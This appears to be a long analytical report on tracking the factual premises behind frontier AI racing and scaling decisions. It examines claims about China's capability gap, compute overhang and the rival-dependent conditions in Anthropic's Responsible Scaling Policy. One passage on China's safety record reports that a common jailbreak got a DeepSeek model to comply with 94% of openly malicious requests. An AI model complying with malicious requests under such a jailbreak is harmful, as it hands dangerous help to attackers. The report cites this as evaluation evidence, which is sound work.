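# Tracking whether the premises behind frontier AI development decisions still hold

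## What does it mean for a decision to rest on a premise?

Tracking a decision's premises means writing down the factual claims it depends on and checking, for as long as the decision stands, whether they still hold. Military planners, intelligence analysts and judges each have their own version of this practice. It matters for artificial intelligence because companies and governments often defend fast development with a factual claim, usually that a rival is close behind and would not stop if they did. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it briefly in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Such a claim can be false from the start or become false later, while the work it justified continues.

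Take a frontier developer, that is, a company that builds the most capable general AI models, and call it A. It has finished one model and is deciding whether to train a stronger one. Its safety team wants six months first, to test the present model and build better safeguards. The executives start at once, because they believe that another developer, B, is only months behind. Their argument runs:

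1. B will match A's present model within six months.
2. B will keep up its pace if A pauses.
3. The safety work would hold up A's training for six months.
4. It would be worse for B to take the lead than for A to train the stronger model without the extra safety work.
5. Therefore A should start training now.

From here on, a *premise* is a factual claim that a decision relies on. Lines 1 to 3 are premises, and together they imply that B would catch up with A before A resumed. Line 1 concerns the *capability gap*, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's measured performance. Line 4 is mostly a value judgement.

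Writing out the lines exposes unstated claims. Line 2, for example, assumes that B's progress does not depend on A's. If B's engineers learn much from A's releases, B will slow down when A pauses, whatever B's managers intend. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar recommends showing such a list to outsiders and telling them that it includes every important assumption the planners could think of. A newcomer will often add one that seemed too obvious to the planners to list.

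The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat the national version of the argument in the same way. They reduce it to four assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The assumptions are that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a decisive advantage over everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who gains that advantage, and that some other actor is racing for AGI or probably will. They oppose racing but accept all four assumptions for the first part of their case, and supporters of racing could readily accept them too.

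### Testing whether a premise bears load

A *load-bearing premise* is one whose failure would change the decision. One can test for this by supposing the premise is false and making the decision again. Dewar's book on a planning method with military origins uses "load-bearing" for the assumptions on which a plan's success most heavily rests. The definition above follows an earlier and more precise wording in The Lateral Lens' *Assumption-Based Planning*, a summary of the method, which calls an assumption important if its negation would significantly change the plan.

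Suppose B needs eighteen months to catch up. A can pause for six months, finish the safety work and still lead by about a year, so the executives no longer have their reason for starting now. The decision therefore rests on line 1. If B needs seven months, line 1 is again false, but A would end its pause only one month ahead, and the executives would probably still want to start now. The important number is the catch-up time at which the decision would change, which here is six months plus whatever margin the executives think safe.

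Much of what people say in support of a decision could be false without changing the decision. For example, A's executives may point to a large order of chips that B has placed. If the order turned out to be a rumour, but B's test results still showed it was five months behind, the decision would stand, because the order was only evidence for line 1 and other evidence could replace it.

The test depends on an honest answer. If A would train the stronger model anyway because customers will pay for it, the decision doesn't rest on any claim about B, however often A's spokespeople mention B. The test can also miss premises when any one of them is enough to support the decision. If A has two rivals, both five months behind, it can be wrong about either one and still have a reason to hurry. The decision changes only if A is wrong about both, so premises are worth negating in groups as well as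 one at a time.

Whether line 2 bears load depends on how A ranks the possible outcomes, which a small game makes plain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. A's payoffs are these:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 | 2 |

With these payoffs, A does better by racing in both columns, so nothing it could learn about B's intentions would change its move. If the 4 is lowered to a 2, on the ground that a hurried model endangers A even when B holds back, racing brings A 2 in either case. Holding back brings 3 if B holds back and 0 if B races, or 3(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the probability that B races. Racing is then the better choice only if 3(1 − *p*) is below 2, that is, if *p* exceeds one third, so the case for racing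 now depends on the claim about B. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting weight on the particular numbers, so the one third is only an illustration. They also argue that A can influence whether B races, in which case A's own decision may help to make line 2 true or false.

A premise can be load-bearing and still need little watching. Dewar therefore also asks how vulnerable an assumption is to future events, and focuses on those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In 1987, he and his colleagues found that a proposed American military doctrine relied on one such assumption, that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The finding led to changes that explicitly addressed keeping that lead. The exercise improved the plan without refuting the assumption, which later became more secure.

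### Lapses, triggers and defaults

Suppose B really was four months behind when A began training. B's next model disappoints, and by autumn B is a year behind. A keeps training, and nobody reconsiders the decision. Line 1 has lapsed. A *lapse* is the point at which a premise stops being true, or someone finds that it never was, while the decision still stands.

A could have prepared for this by choosing an *indicator*, an observable sign that the premise is weakening or strengthening, such as B's score on a named test. It could also have set a *trigger*, an observation that starts a review or puts a commitment into effect, such as two successive models from B that are more than nine months behind. Dewar uses the term "signposts" for much the same idea. A also needs a *default*, the course it will take when the evidence is unclear. If one company's default is to keep training and another's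 is to pause, they will act in opposite ways on the same unclear evidence, even if their triggers are identical.

Real triggers appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued the first, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If-then commitments are a key part of these frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Their general form, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits to Holden Karnofsky, is that once a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place.

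There the trigger is a fact about the developer's own model. In a *premise-contingent commitment*, whether the promise applies depends on some other stated fact, such as one about competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains several. In one, the company promises to delay development as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, provided it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell. It will then use its best judgement, so outsiders cannot predict what it will do.

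Evidence for line 1 could come from several sources. Some rivals release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the public can test claims about them. For other models, A must rely on published results and whatever access B sells. Government evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test models and may see more than the public does. Intelligence agencies collect secret information on foreign programmes, which they can share with a government but seldom with the people who want to check it.

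### Three kinds of failure

Some premises were never true. B may have been two years behind all along, and A's analysts trusted an inflated announcement. In his foreword to Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, suggests that many analysts who proved badly wrong had reasoned soundly from a plausible but mistaken premise. He also suggests that some of those premises were the output of another model rather than observations. A figure like "four months behind" could easily be one of these. An analyst may have derived it from an estimate of B's computing power, which rests on a guess about B's suppliers, and by the time it reaches A's board it looks like a measurement.

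Other premises were true at first but later stopped being true. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that Chinese and Japanese developers had drawn closer to the American leaders faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated. A company that had chosen to go slowly because its lead was comfortable would have had to reconsider. People inside an organisation can easily miss such a change. Dewar describes organisations whose original assumptions become embedded in operating procedures and culture, until nobody can challenge them because everybody accepts them.

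A third group of premises is too vague to be proved false, such as the premise that China is "close behind". Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for a difference of 2.7% between the best American and the best Chinese model in March 2026. The following month, the analyst Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China's top models lagged by "several months or more". These statements are compatible, and someone could cite either to argue that China is close behind or that America has a clear lead. Until someone specifies the rival, measure, date and threshold, no observation can count against the premise, and a decision can go on resting on it indefinitely.

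A commitment can be vague about the response as well as the premise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most frameworks hedge their promises to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Even a precise trigger achieves little if the developer has promised only to consider pausing when it occurs.

Better sources help against a premise that was never true, and a fixed review date helps against one that has stopped being true. Neither helps with a vague premise, which someone has to rewrite before anyone can check it.

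### Facts and values

Line 4 of A's argument is different because it rests partly on a value judgment. Its factual parts are what B would do with a lead, how long the lead would last, and how much danger the missing safety work adds. But two directors who agreed on all of these could still disagree about whether to accept a 2% risk of disaster to keep B from leading, and no measurement of B's models would settle that disagreement.

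Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish two versions of the case for racing, based on different values. The self-interested version is that a nation should race if racing serves that nation. The moral version, if it gives everyone's interests equal weight, also depends on the claim that this nation's victory would be much better for the world. An official can accept the self-interested version without the moral one, and evidence that bears on one may not affect the other.

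Separating values from facts also shows when a decision doesn't depend on a factual premise. In the remarks that Curi and colleagues quote, Bessent went on to say that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Someone who means that literally has a reason to press on however far behind China is, as long as it has any chance of catching up, so their decision hardly depends on the claim that China is months behind. But the same claim may be decisive for someone who weighs a Chinese lead against the danger of an accident.

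An argument can also combine a sound factual premise with a doubtful one. Chan's testimony supports the view that Chinese developers are not far behind the leaders. But Chan also holds that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services, not to achieve AGI. If so, the assumption that the Chinese state is racing to AGI is doubtful, even though the gap is small. Chinese companies may have different aims. Confirming a premise also does not always help the side that relies on it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) grants the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence, including that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and argues that if they hold, the race is extremely dangerous.

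### What follows when a premise fails

If line 1 fails, A's argument for starting now fails too, but the decision may still be right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list reasons for speed that do not depend on a rival: aligned AGI, meaning AGI that acts as its makers intend, could bring large benefits, which are better to have sooner, and alignment research may depend on having more capable systems to study. A's executives could turn to either reason. *Substitution* means replacing a failed justification with a new one while the programme continues, and it need not be dishonest. But the new argument has different premises and may support different conduct. If the reason for haste is to get the benefits early, the loss from a six-month pause is six months of benefits rather than the lead, and the safety work may well be worth that loss.

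American administrative law has a developed answer to this situation. *Geller v. Federal Communications Commission*, decided by the D.C. Circuit in 1979, concerned rules for cable television. The Commission had adopted some of them in 1972 because broadcasters, cable operators and copyright owners had agreed on them, and the agreement was supposed to help a new copyright law through Congress. Congress passed the law in 1976. Six weeks later the Commission refused a request to re-examine the rules and left them in place, saying the petitions contained no evidence to help it judge whether the rules were still justified. The court rejected that approach, observing that even a statute that depends on a premise "may become invalid if subsequently that predicate disappears". It sent the matter back for the Commission to determine whether the rules still served the public interest, without finding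 them harmful or striking them down.

The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) deals with substitution. In 2017 the department ended a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The only reason it gave was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later a new secretary defended the same decision and added policy reasons. All parties agreed that the department could end the programme, but the Court refused to consider the added reasons because critics and judges would otherwise have to "chase a moving target". The department could explain its original reason more fully, or it could "deal with the problem afresh" and make a new decision for any reasons it chose.

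The Court also recalled an older case about how much of a decision must change when a premise fails. Regulators had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, then concluded that the seatbelts would not protect people and dropped the whole requirement. Their finding justified removing the seatbelt option, but it was no reason to give up airbags. Similarly, if A learns that B is close behind in writing software but far behind in everything else, A still has its reason to hurry in software but has lost it in other fields.

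These duties bind federal agencies, not private companies. If A's executives replace one reason for training the model with another, a court ordinarily won't send the decision back to them.

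## Which factual claims are used to justify racing or scaling?

Companies and officials who defend fast AI development rely mainly on seven factual claims. Five are about a rival, nearly always China. The other two are about what a developer gains by working on the most capable models, or loses by waiting. People seldom state these claims precisely enough to check, so the table restates each in a form that evidence could contradict, using example thresholds. *Superintelligence* here means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything.

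| Claim | A version that could prove false | How quickly it could change |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is close behind | China's best model matches what America's best could do six months earlier, on tests named in advance | With one model release |
| The rival is trying to build the same thing | China's leaders have funded a project whose aim is superintelligence | With one decision, which outsiders may learn of late |
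| Arriving first gives a lasting advantage | A country that leads by a year will still lead by at least a year two years later | Within months, if AI takes over AI research |
| The rival would handle the technology worse | New Chinese models comply with harmful requests more often than new American ones | With each release for safety practice, over years for politics |
| The rival would not match restraint | If American developers verifiably paused large training runs for six months, Chinese developers would carry on | With one agreement |
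| A company must be at the frontier to influence safety | Other developers adopt safety measures from the leaders that they would ignore from a company a year behind | Over a few generations of models |
| Delay stores up computing power | The world's stock of AI chips would grow almost as fast if the leading developers halved their orders | Over the years it takes to build chip factories |

### How close China is, and why

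Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on two possible futures for AI competition, puts American models "at least several months ahead" of China's best. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, opposes much of what Anthropic recommends but thinks the gap is even smaller, at two or three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14. So people on both sides of the policy debate accept that China is close, however hard the gap is to measure.

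Anthropic and Graylin disagree about why Chinese developers keep up. Anthropic acknowledges the developers' talent but says they keep up through smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by cutting off these sources. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese companies ran through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Graylin replies that most developers distil from one another and that researchers in China publish over 40% of the world's AI papers. Anthropic's count shows that distillation happens on a large scale, but not how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from it. Comparing a developer's progress before and after it loses access to the models it distils from would be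 better evidence.

Anthropic's explanation of why China is close also weakens the argument that China would race ahead if America paused. A follower that learns from the leader's models could still close the present gap during a pause, but would find it harder to pull ahead.

### What China's leaders want

Anthropic writes that the Chinese Communist Party is "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power and has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips. But a government can want to lead in AI without seeking superintelligence. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz looked for evidence on this in early 2025 and found no clear statement from the Party on whether it would pursue AI capable of giving one country world domination. The evidence he did find suggested that the Party was mostly interested in specific applications.

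In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers interpret "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The essay may express only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

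If Sheehan's reading is right, the idea of runaway AI has reached the Party's senior publications. But the essay doesn't show what the leadership intends to do, since a government that expects an intelligence explosion might try either to get there first or to prevent one.

Decisions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of a government's priorities. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying them. According to Graylin, remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that Nvidia had not sold any. Yet Anthropic itself points out that Chinese developers name a shortage of chips as their main constraint. A government that put superintelligence above everything else would probably have let them buy the chips. Beijing may be accepting slower progress now to build up its own chip industry,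 but that would still be a sign that it doesn't expect the next two years to decide everything.

The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist speaks openly of AI that improves itself. On balance, the evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are pursuing self-improving AI and that the state wants broad strength in AI, but not that the state has committed to superintelligence. Mateusz warns that an American crash programme might provoke a Chinese one, in which case the premise would become true because people acted on it.

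### Whether the leader keeps its lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give the first country to reach it "a decisive economic and military advantage". Anthropic is more moderate and rejects the idea that the race has a finish line, but it argues that a lead in chips would grow into a lasting lead in AI. Its reasons are that more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that AI will increasingly help to build its successors.

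The law professors Arbel and Tokson think most technological leads fade as competitors learn from the leader. OpenAI revealed little about how o1, its first reasoning model, worked when it released the model in September 2024. But competitors learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and practical know-how. That exception supports Anthropic's case, which begins with chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's total output of computing performance is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

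Arbel and Tokson also accept that self-improving AI could make a lead last, if its returns were exponential. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, modelled when that would happen. The model follows two economies and the gaps between them in the quality of their AI and in how widely they use it. Four numbers matter most:

- λₓ is the effect of the quality gap on its own growth. It is negative if copying closes the gap, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen it.
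- λ_z is the equivalent for the gap in use, and Sytsma always makes it negative.
- ρ is how strongly better AI leads to wider use.
- β is how strongly wider use helps a developer to improve its AI.

If λₓ is positive, the lead feeds on itself. If λₓ is negative and hardware is plentiful, the lead still widens when

βρ > λₓλ_z.

In one of Sytsma's scenarios, both λs are −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.04 and the left-hand side is 0.81, so the lead grows even though AI isn't improving itself. If β and ρ were both 0.1, the left-hand side would be 0.01 and the lead would close.

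Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with numbers drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead closed in only about 20% of them, whether the head start lasted three months or two years. Much of this apparent support for a lasting advantage comes from the choice of ranges. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed a self-widening quality gap. Of all the simulations in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, 96% included that assumption. In the other simulations where the lead persisted, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Sytsma presents the results as possible outcomes, not a forecast.

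The upper limit of 0.5 comes from multiplying three numbers. AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make progress four times as fast, adding 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. Half of that affects the quality of AI, and a quarter of that half stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can, so the result is 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53. The one-quarter share is an assumption, which Arbel and Tokson dispute. If the leader kept only a twentieth, the result would be about 0.1, and the quality gap would still widen, but a fifth as fast.

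So a lasting advantage depends largely on how much AI research AI can do and how much of the gain leaks to rivals. AI was clearly speeding up research at OpenAI by September, when Fortune (2026) reported that the company's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning.

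### Anthropic and Ding on timing

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, questions seven of Anthropic's assumptions in his ChinAI response, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. The most important disagreement is about when transformative AI will arrive and how long it will then take to change the balance of power.

Anthropic expects transformative AI to "have arrived" by 2028. Ding points out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the date as 2026 or 2027 in January 2025, and jokes that the technology is always two years away. This is not Ding's best argument, because arrival in 2027 is compatible with Anthropic's forecast, and sceptics' forecasts have fared badly too. Premises for going slowly can also lapse. For example, Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued against AGI by 2027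 partly on the grounds that models could not reason. The best score on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC was then 43%, against a human average of 84%. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the puzzles' harder successor, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

Ding's argument about the second part is stronger. Anthropic writes that a government with a new military AI capability could deploy it "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, and all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, so even if a Chinese developer matched an American model, Chinese industry and the army might not make equal use of it.

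An 18-month American lead in building AI models can be decisive on Anthropic's premise of fast adoption but minor on Ding's premise of slow, uneven adoption. If armies adopt new models within weeks, America also leads by nearly 18 months in military AI. If adoption takes ten years in one country and thirteen in the other, the three-year difference matters more than who built the model first.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, which supports Anthropic's position for software work. Military use has been slower. Graylin writes that American certification for national-security use can take over a year, and that planners of recent operations in Iran reportedly used a model that was 20 months old. These delays are much longer than weeks but far shorter than decades. Ding's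 historical cases also can't settle what happens if AI itself does much of the adoption work. He briefly considers this possibility and replies that even a three-person OpenAI team, building a product entirely with AI-written code, had to reorganise its work and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up.

Anthropic and Ding favor different policies because they start from different premises about timing. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, while Ding thinks such controls may push China to build its own advanced chips and supply chains. That would happen too late to matter if the next two years are decisive, but if the contest lasts a decade or more, China has time to become self-sufficient and the controls may have achieved little.

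### Whether China would be more dangerous, and whether it would hold back

The claim that China would handle AI worse combines two fears, the first of which is that Chinese developers take less care. Anthropic notes that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Graylin answers that China regulates its AI industry more heavily than most countries and that its government reviews models before public release. But such reviews protect against dangerous capabilities only if the reviewers test for them.

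American developers have a real advantage on such tests, but the tests cover only whether models refuse harmful requests. American developers have no solution for keeping control of superintelligence either. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who wrote in September that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one.

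The other fear is repression. Anthropic points to the Chinese state's use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang, and argues that AI could free an authoritarian government from depending on human enforcers. Ding shares the concern about surveillance, but thinks it is a big leap to conclude that authoritarian rule would spread across the world if China kept pace in AI. The evidence for repression inside China is much stronger than the evidence that Chinese AI would spread it abroad. How much accident risk to accept to prevent either is a question of values.

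The claim that China would not match restraint is harder to test, because American developers have not yet paused. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation" (quoted by Mateusz). Beijing's controls on H200 purchases suggest that this is no longer true, if it ever was. But Beijing imposed them for its own reasons, so they don't show that it would slow down in return for an American pause. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

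There is little evidence for either prediction. Small, verifiable steps would provide better evidence than more statements. If American developers delayed one type of training run for three months and asked China to do the same, they would learn something from its response whether or not it agreed.

### Influence from the frontier

AI companies also argue that they need to build the most capable models to make AI safer. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Anthropic makes a similar argument at the national level, that an American lead gives America more influence over AI safety in China and elsewhere.

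Some problems plausibly appear only in very capable models. To study those problems, safety researchers need access to such models, but their employer doesn't necessarily have to build them. Developers can give outsiders access, and some research can use open-weight models that are a few months older. OpenAI's statement also describes only its own experience, which consisted largely of work on its own models.

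The evidence for influence over other companies is somewhat better. Other companies followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks, so developers do copy one another, but it is hard to tell whether they would have copied a less advanced company too. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly. His testimony counts against the idea that being at the frontier has been enough to make the companies careful, though they might have behaved worse without the safety researchers they employ.

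In 2023, OpenAI wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. This is a useful standard, but it is still too vague to check because OpenAI didn't say how to measure the ratio.

### The surplus of computing power

In the 2023 document, OpenAI also argued for moving early on the grounds that shorter timelines to AGI would probably bring a slower takeoff, meaning a more gradual rise from the first AGI to much stronger systems. It expected this because there would be "less of a compute overhang", or less computing power that developers could suddenly put to use once they had the right algorithm.

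Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year, whatever AI developers do. If they build larger models each year, the supply of chips limits each step, and people can study every new model before the next. If they stop for ten years and then resume, they have about a thousand times as much computing power and could make ten years of progress in one jump. By this reasoning, starting early avoids the jump and gives safety researchers more time with models of intermediate ability.

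The key premise is that the supply of chips grows regardless of what developers do, but OpenAI is now one of the reasons it grows. In February 2026 the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that a July presentation gave a figure of about $856 billion, though this may include more kinds of infrastructure. OpenAI has agreed to secure up to roughly eight gigawatts of capacity at a single site in Ohio, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that another site will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by late 2028.

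When a developer's own orders pay for new chips and data centres, waiting no longer builds up computing power as the 2023 argument assumed, because a developer that waited and cancelled its orders would leave the world with fewer chips. Building faster increases the computing power that any sudden improvement in algorithms could use.

OpenAI's best reply is that chips in constant use are not a surplus. If every new generation of models immediately uses the available hardware, progress remains gradual however much hardware there is. This is right but incomplete, because a company can switch chips from serving customers to training or running a new system. The reply is convincing only to the extent that such a switch would be slow, and OpenAI could publish evidence on how long it would take.

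OpenAI could also say that other companies would build the same data centres if it didn't. That may be true, since chip makers have many customers, but it replaces a claim about how technology develops with one about what competitors would do, which needs different evidence. Or OpenAI could drop the overhang argument and defend its expansion by the benefits of AI and the demand for it, which would be substitution. That may be a good defence, but it gives no reason to think that building faster makes AI safer.

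In the same document, OpenAI wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models. OpenAI can fairly say that it isn't bound by any such agreement. The overhang argument still applies to one kind of pause. If developers stopped training but companies kept making chips for ten years, a surplus of chips would build up. A pause that also covered chip production would largely avoid this.

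### Which claims depend on one another

Mateusz separates the case for a national race into four theses: AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage; it would be good for America to have that advantage; America can achieve it soon enough to justify the investment; and racing is still the best course after allowing for how rivals react. The fourth could be false even if the others are true, for example if an American programme provokes an attack. The second is largely about values, so evidence about technology hardly affects it.

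The claims about China's aims and its restraint are closely linked. If the Chinese state isn't pursuing superintelligence, America has less reason to fear that it would use a pause to get there first, although Chinese companies might still try. The claim that the race is close is in tension with the claim that the winner would gain a lasting advantage. If leads naturally grow, it is odd that the American lead shrank from over a year to a few months while America had far more computing power. Supporters of racing can answer that AI has only recently begun to speed up its own development, so leads will start to grow now. But then the case for urgency and the case for a lasting advantage both depend on self-improvement, and evidence against it would weaken both.

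If the argument needs four independent claims to be true, someone who is 80% sure of each should be only about 41% sure that all four are true. The figure is higher if the claims tend to be true or false together, but a single discovery can then overturn several of them.

The claims about influence and stored computing power do not depend on China's progress. A company could accept that China was five years behind and still cite either claim as a reason to build the next model. The claim about influence depends on other developers continuing to build AI, since otherwise there would be nobody to influence, and the claim about stored computing power depends on chip production continuing.

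## How do companies' safety frameworks make commitments depend on rivals?

A developer that thinks its rivals are close behind may hand the lead to a less careful company if it promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short. But a safety framework that promises nothing achieves little, so several large developers have written conditions about rivals into their promises. Anthropic's framework is the oldest of these, and its condition has changed a good deal since 2023.

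### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2025

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy's rules for updates made an exception for a "situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help with the defence. A competitor that was merely careless would probably not have qualified. In such an emergency, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would publish its reasons as far as possible.

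GovAI points out that version 2 of Anthropic's framework, from October 2024, broadened the exception. In a footnote to version 2.2, the last wording before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

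Anthropic changed the reason for the exception as well as its breadth. In 2023 it would have loosened its restrictions because it needed AI to help stop a catastrophe, but by 2024 it would have done so because its own restraint would make little difference. It had rejected that later reasoning in the first version, where it said it would not consider what other companies' language models could already do when judging how dangerous a model was, because doing so might start a "race to the bottom".

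In all these versions, though, the strict safeguards stayed in place unless Anthropic concluded that a rival was behaving badly enough.

### What version 3 requires

GovAI describes Anthropic's earlier safety policy as starting from a high level of safeguards, which the company would lower only if competitors were lax. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, starts from a lower level, and Anthropic goes higher only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic now recommends the more demanding safeguards for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone.

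Appendix A lists the circumstances in which rivals' conduct or progress does bind the company. Anthropic describes three scenarios in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026:

| Scenario | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
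| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

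The lead scenario depends on Anthropic's lead over all competitors, wherever they are based. If an American developer were two months behind Anthropic, the scenario probably wouldn't apply, even if the best Chinese developer were two years behind. Public argument about racing is mostly about China, but whether this scenario applies may well depend on a company in the same city as Anthropic.

The scenario about strong safety measures depends on rivals' safeguards as well as their progress, and one lax or secretive competitor is enough to prevent it from applying. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each of five competitors met the scenario's conditions, and those judgements were independent, it could be only about 59% sure that all five did.

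General upleveling is by far the easiest to check, because it concerns a safeguard that a competitor already uses, so checking it requires no forecast. It also creates the weakest obligation, because Anthropic has to delay only in the two scenarios that require evidence about the whole field.

None of the three covers a rival that is close behind and careless, the case supporters of racing usually have in mind. Anthropic also has no firm duty to delay if it cannot tell whether its rivals are close or careful. Since version 3.1, it has stated explicitly that it may pause in other circumstances, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. That is a statement of intent, and no observation of a rival would trigger it.

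### The trigger for the promises to delay

Both promises to delay apply only once highly capable models exist, meaning models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely to follow. Doubling the pace is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, a year at double the pace is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

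Anthropic has revised this trigger several times. Before version 3.0, it also had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to produce what GovAI calls an "affirmative case", an explanation of how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote on the policy's updates page that its latest model did not cross the lower threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0. In July, it added that steady progress would not meet the remaining threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. This is sensible because Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration, but anyone tracking the trigger since January would have had to start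 again at least twice.

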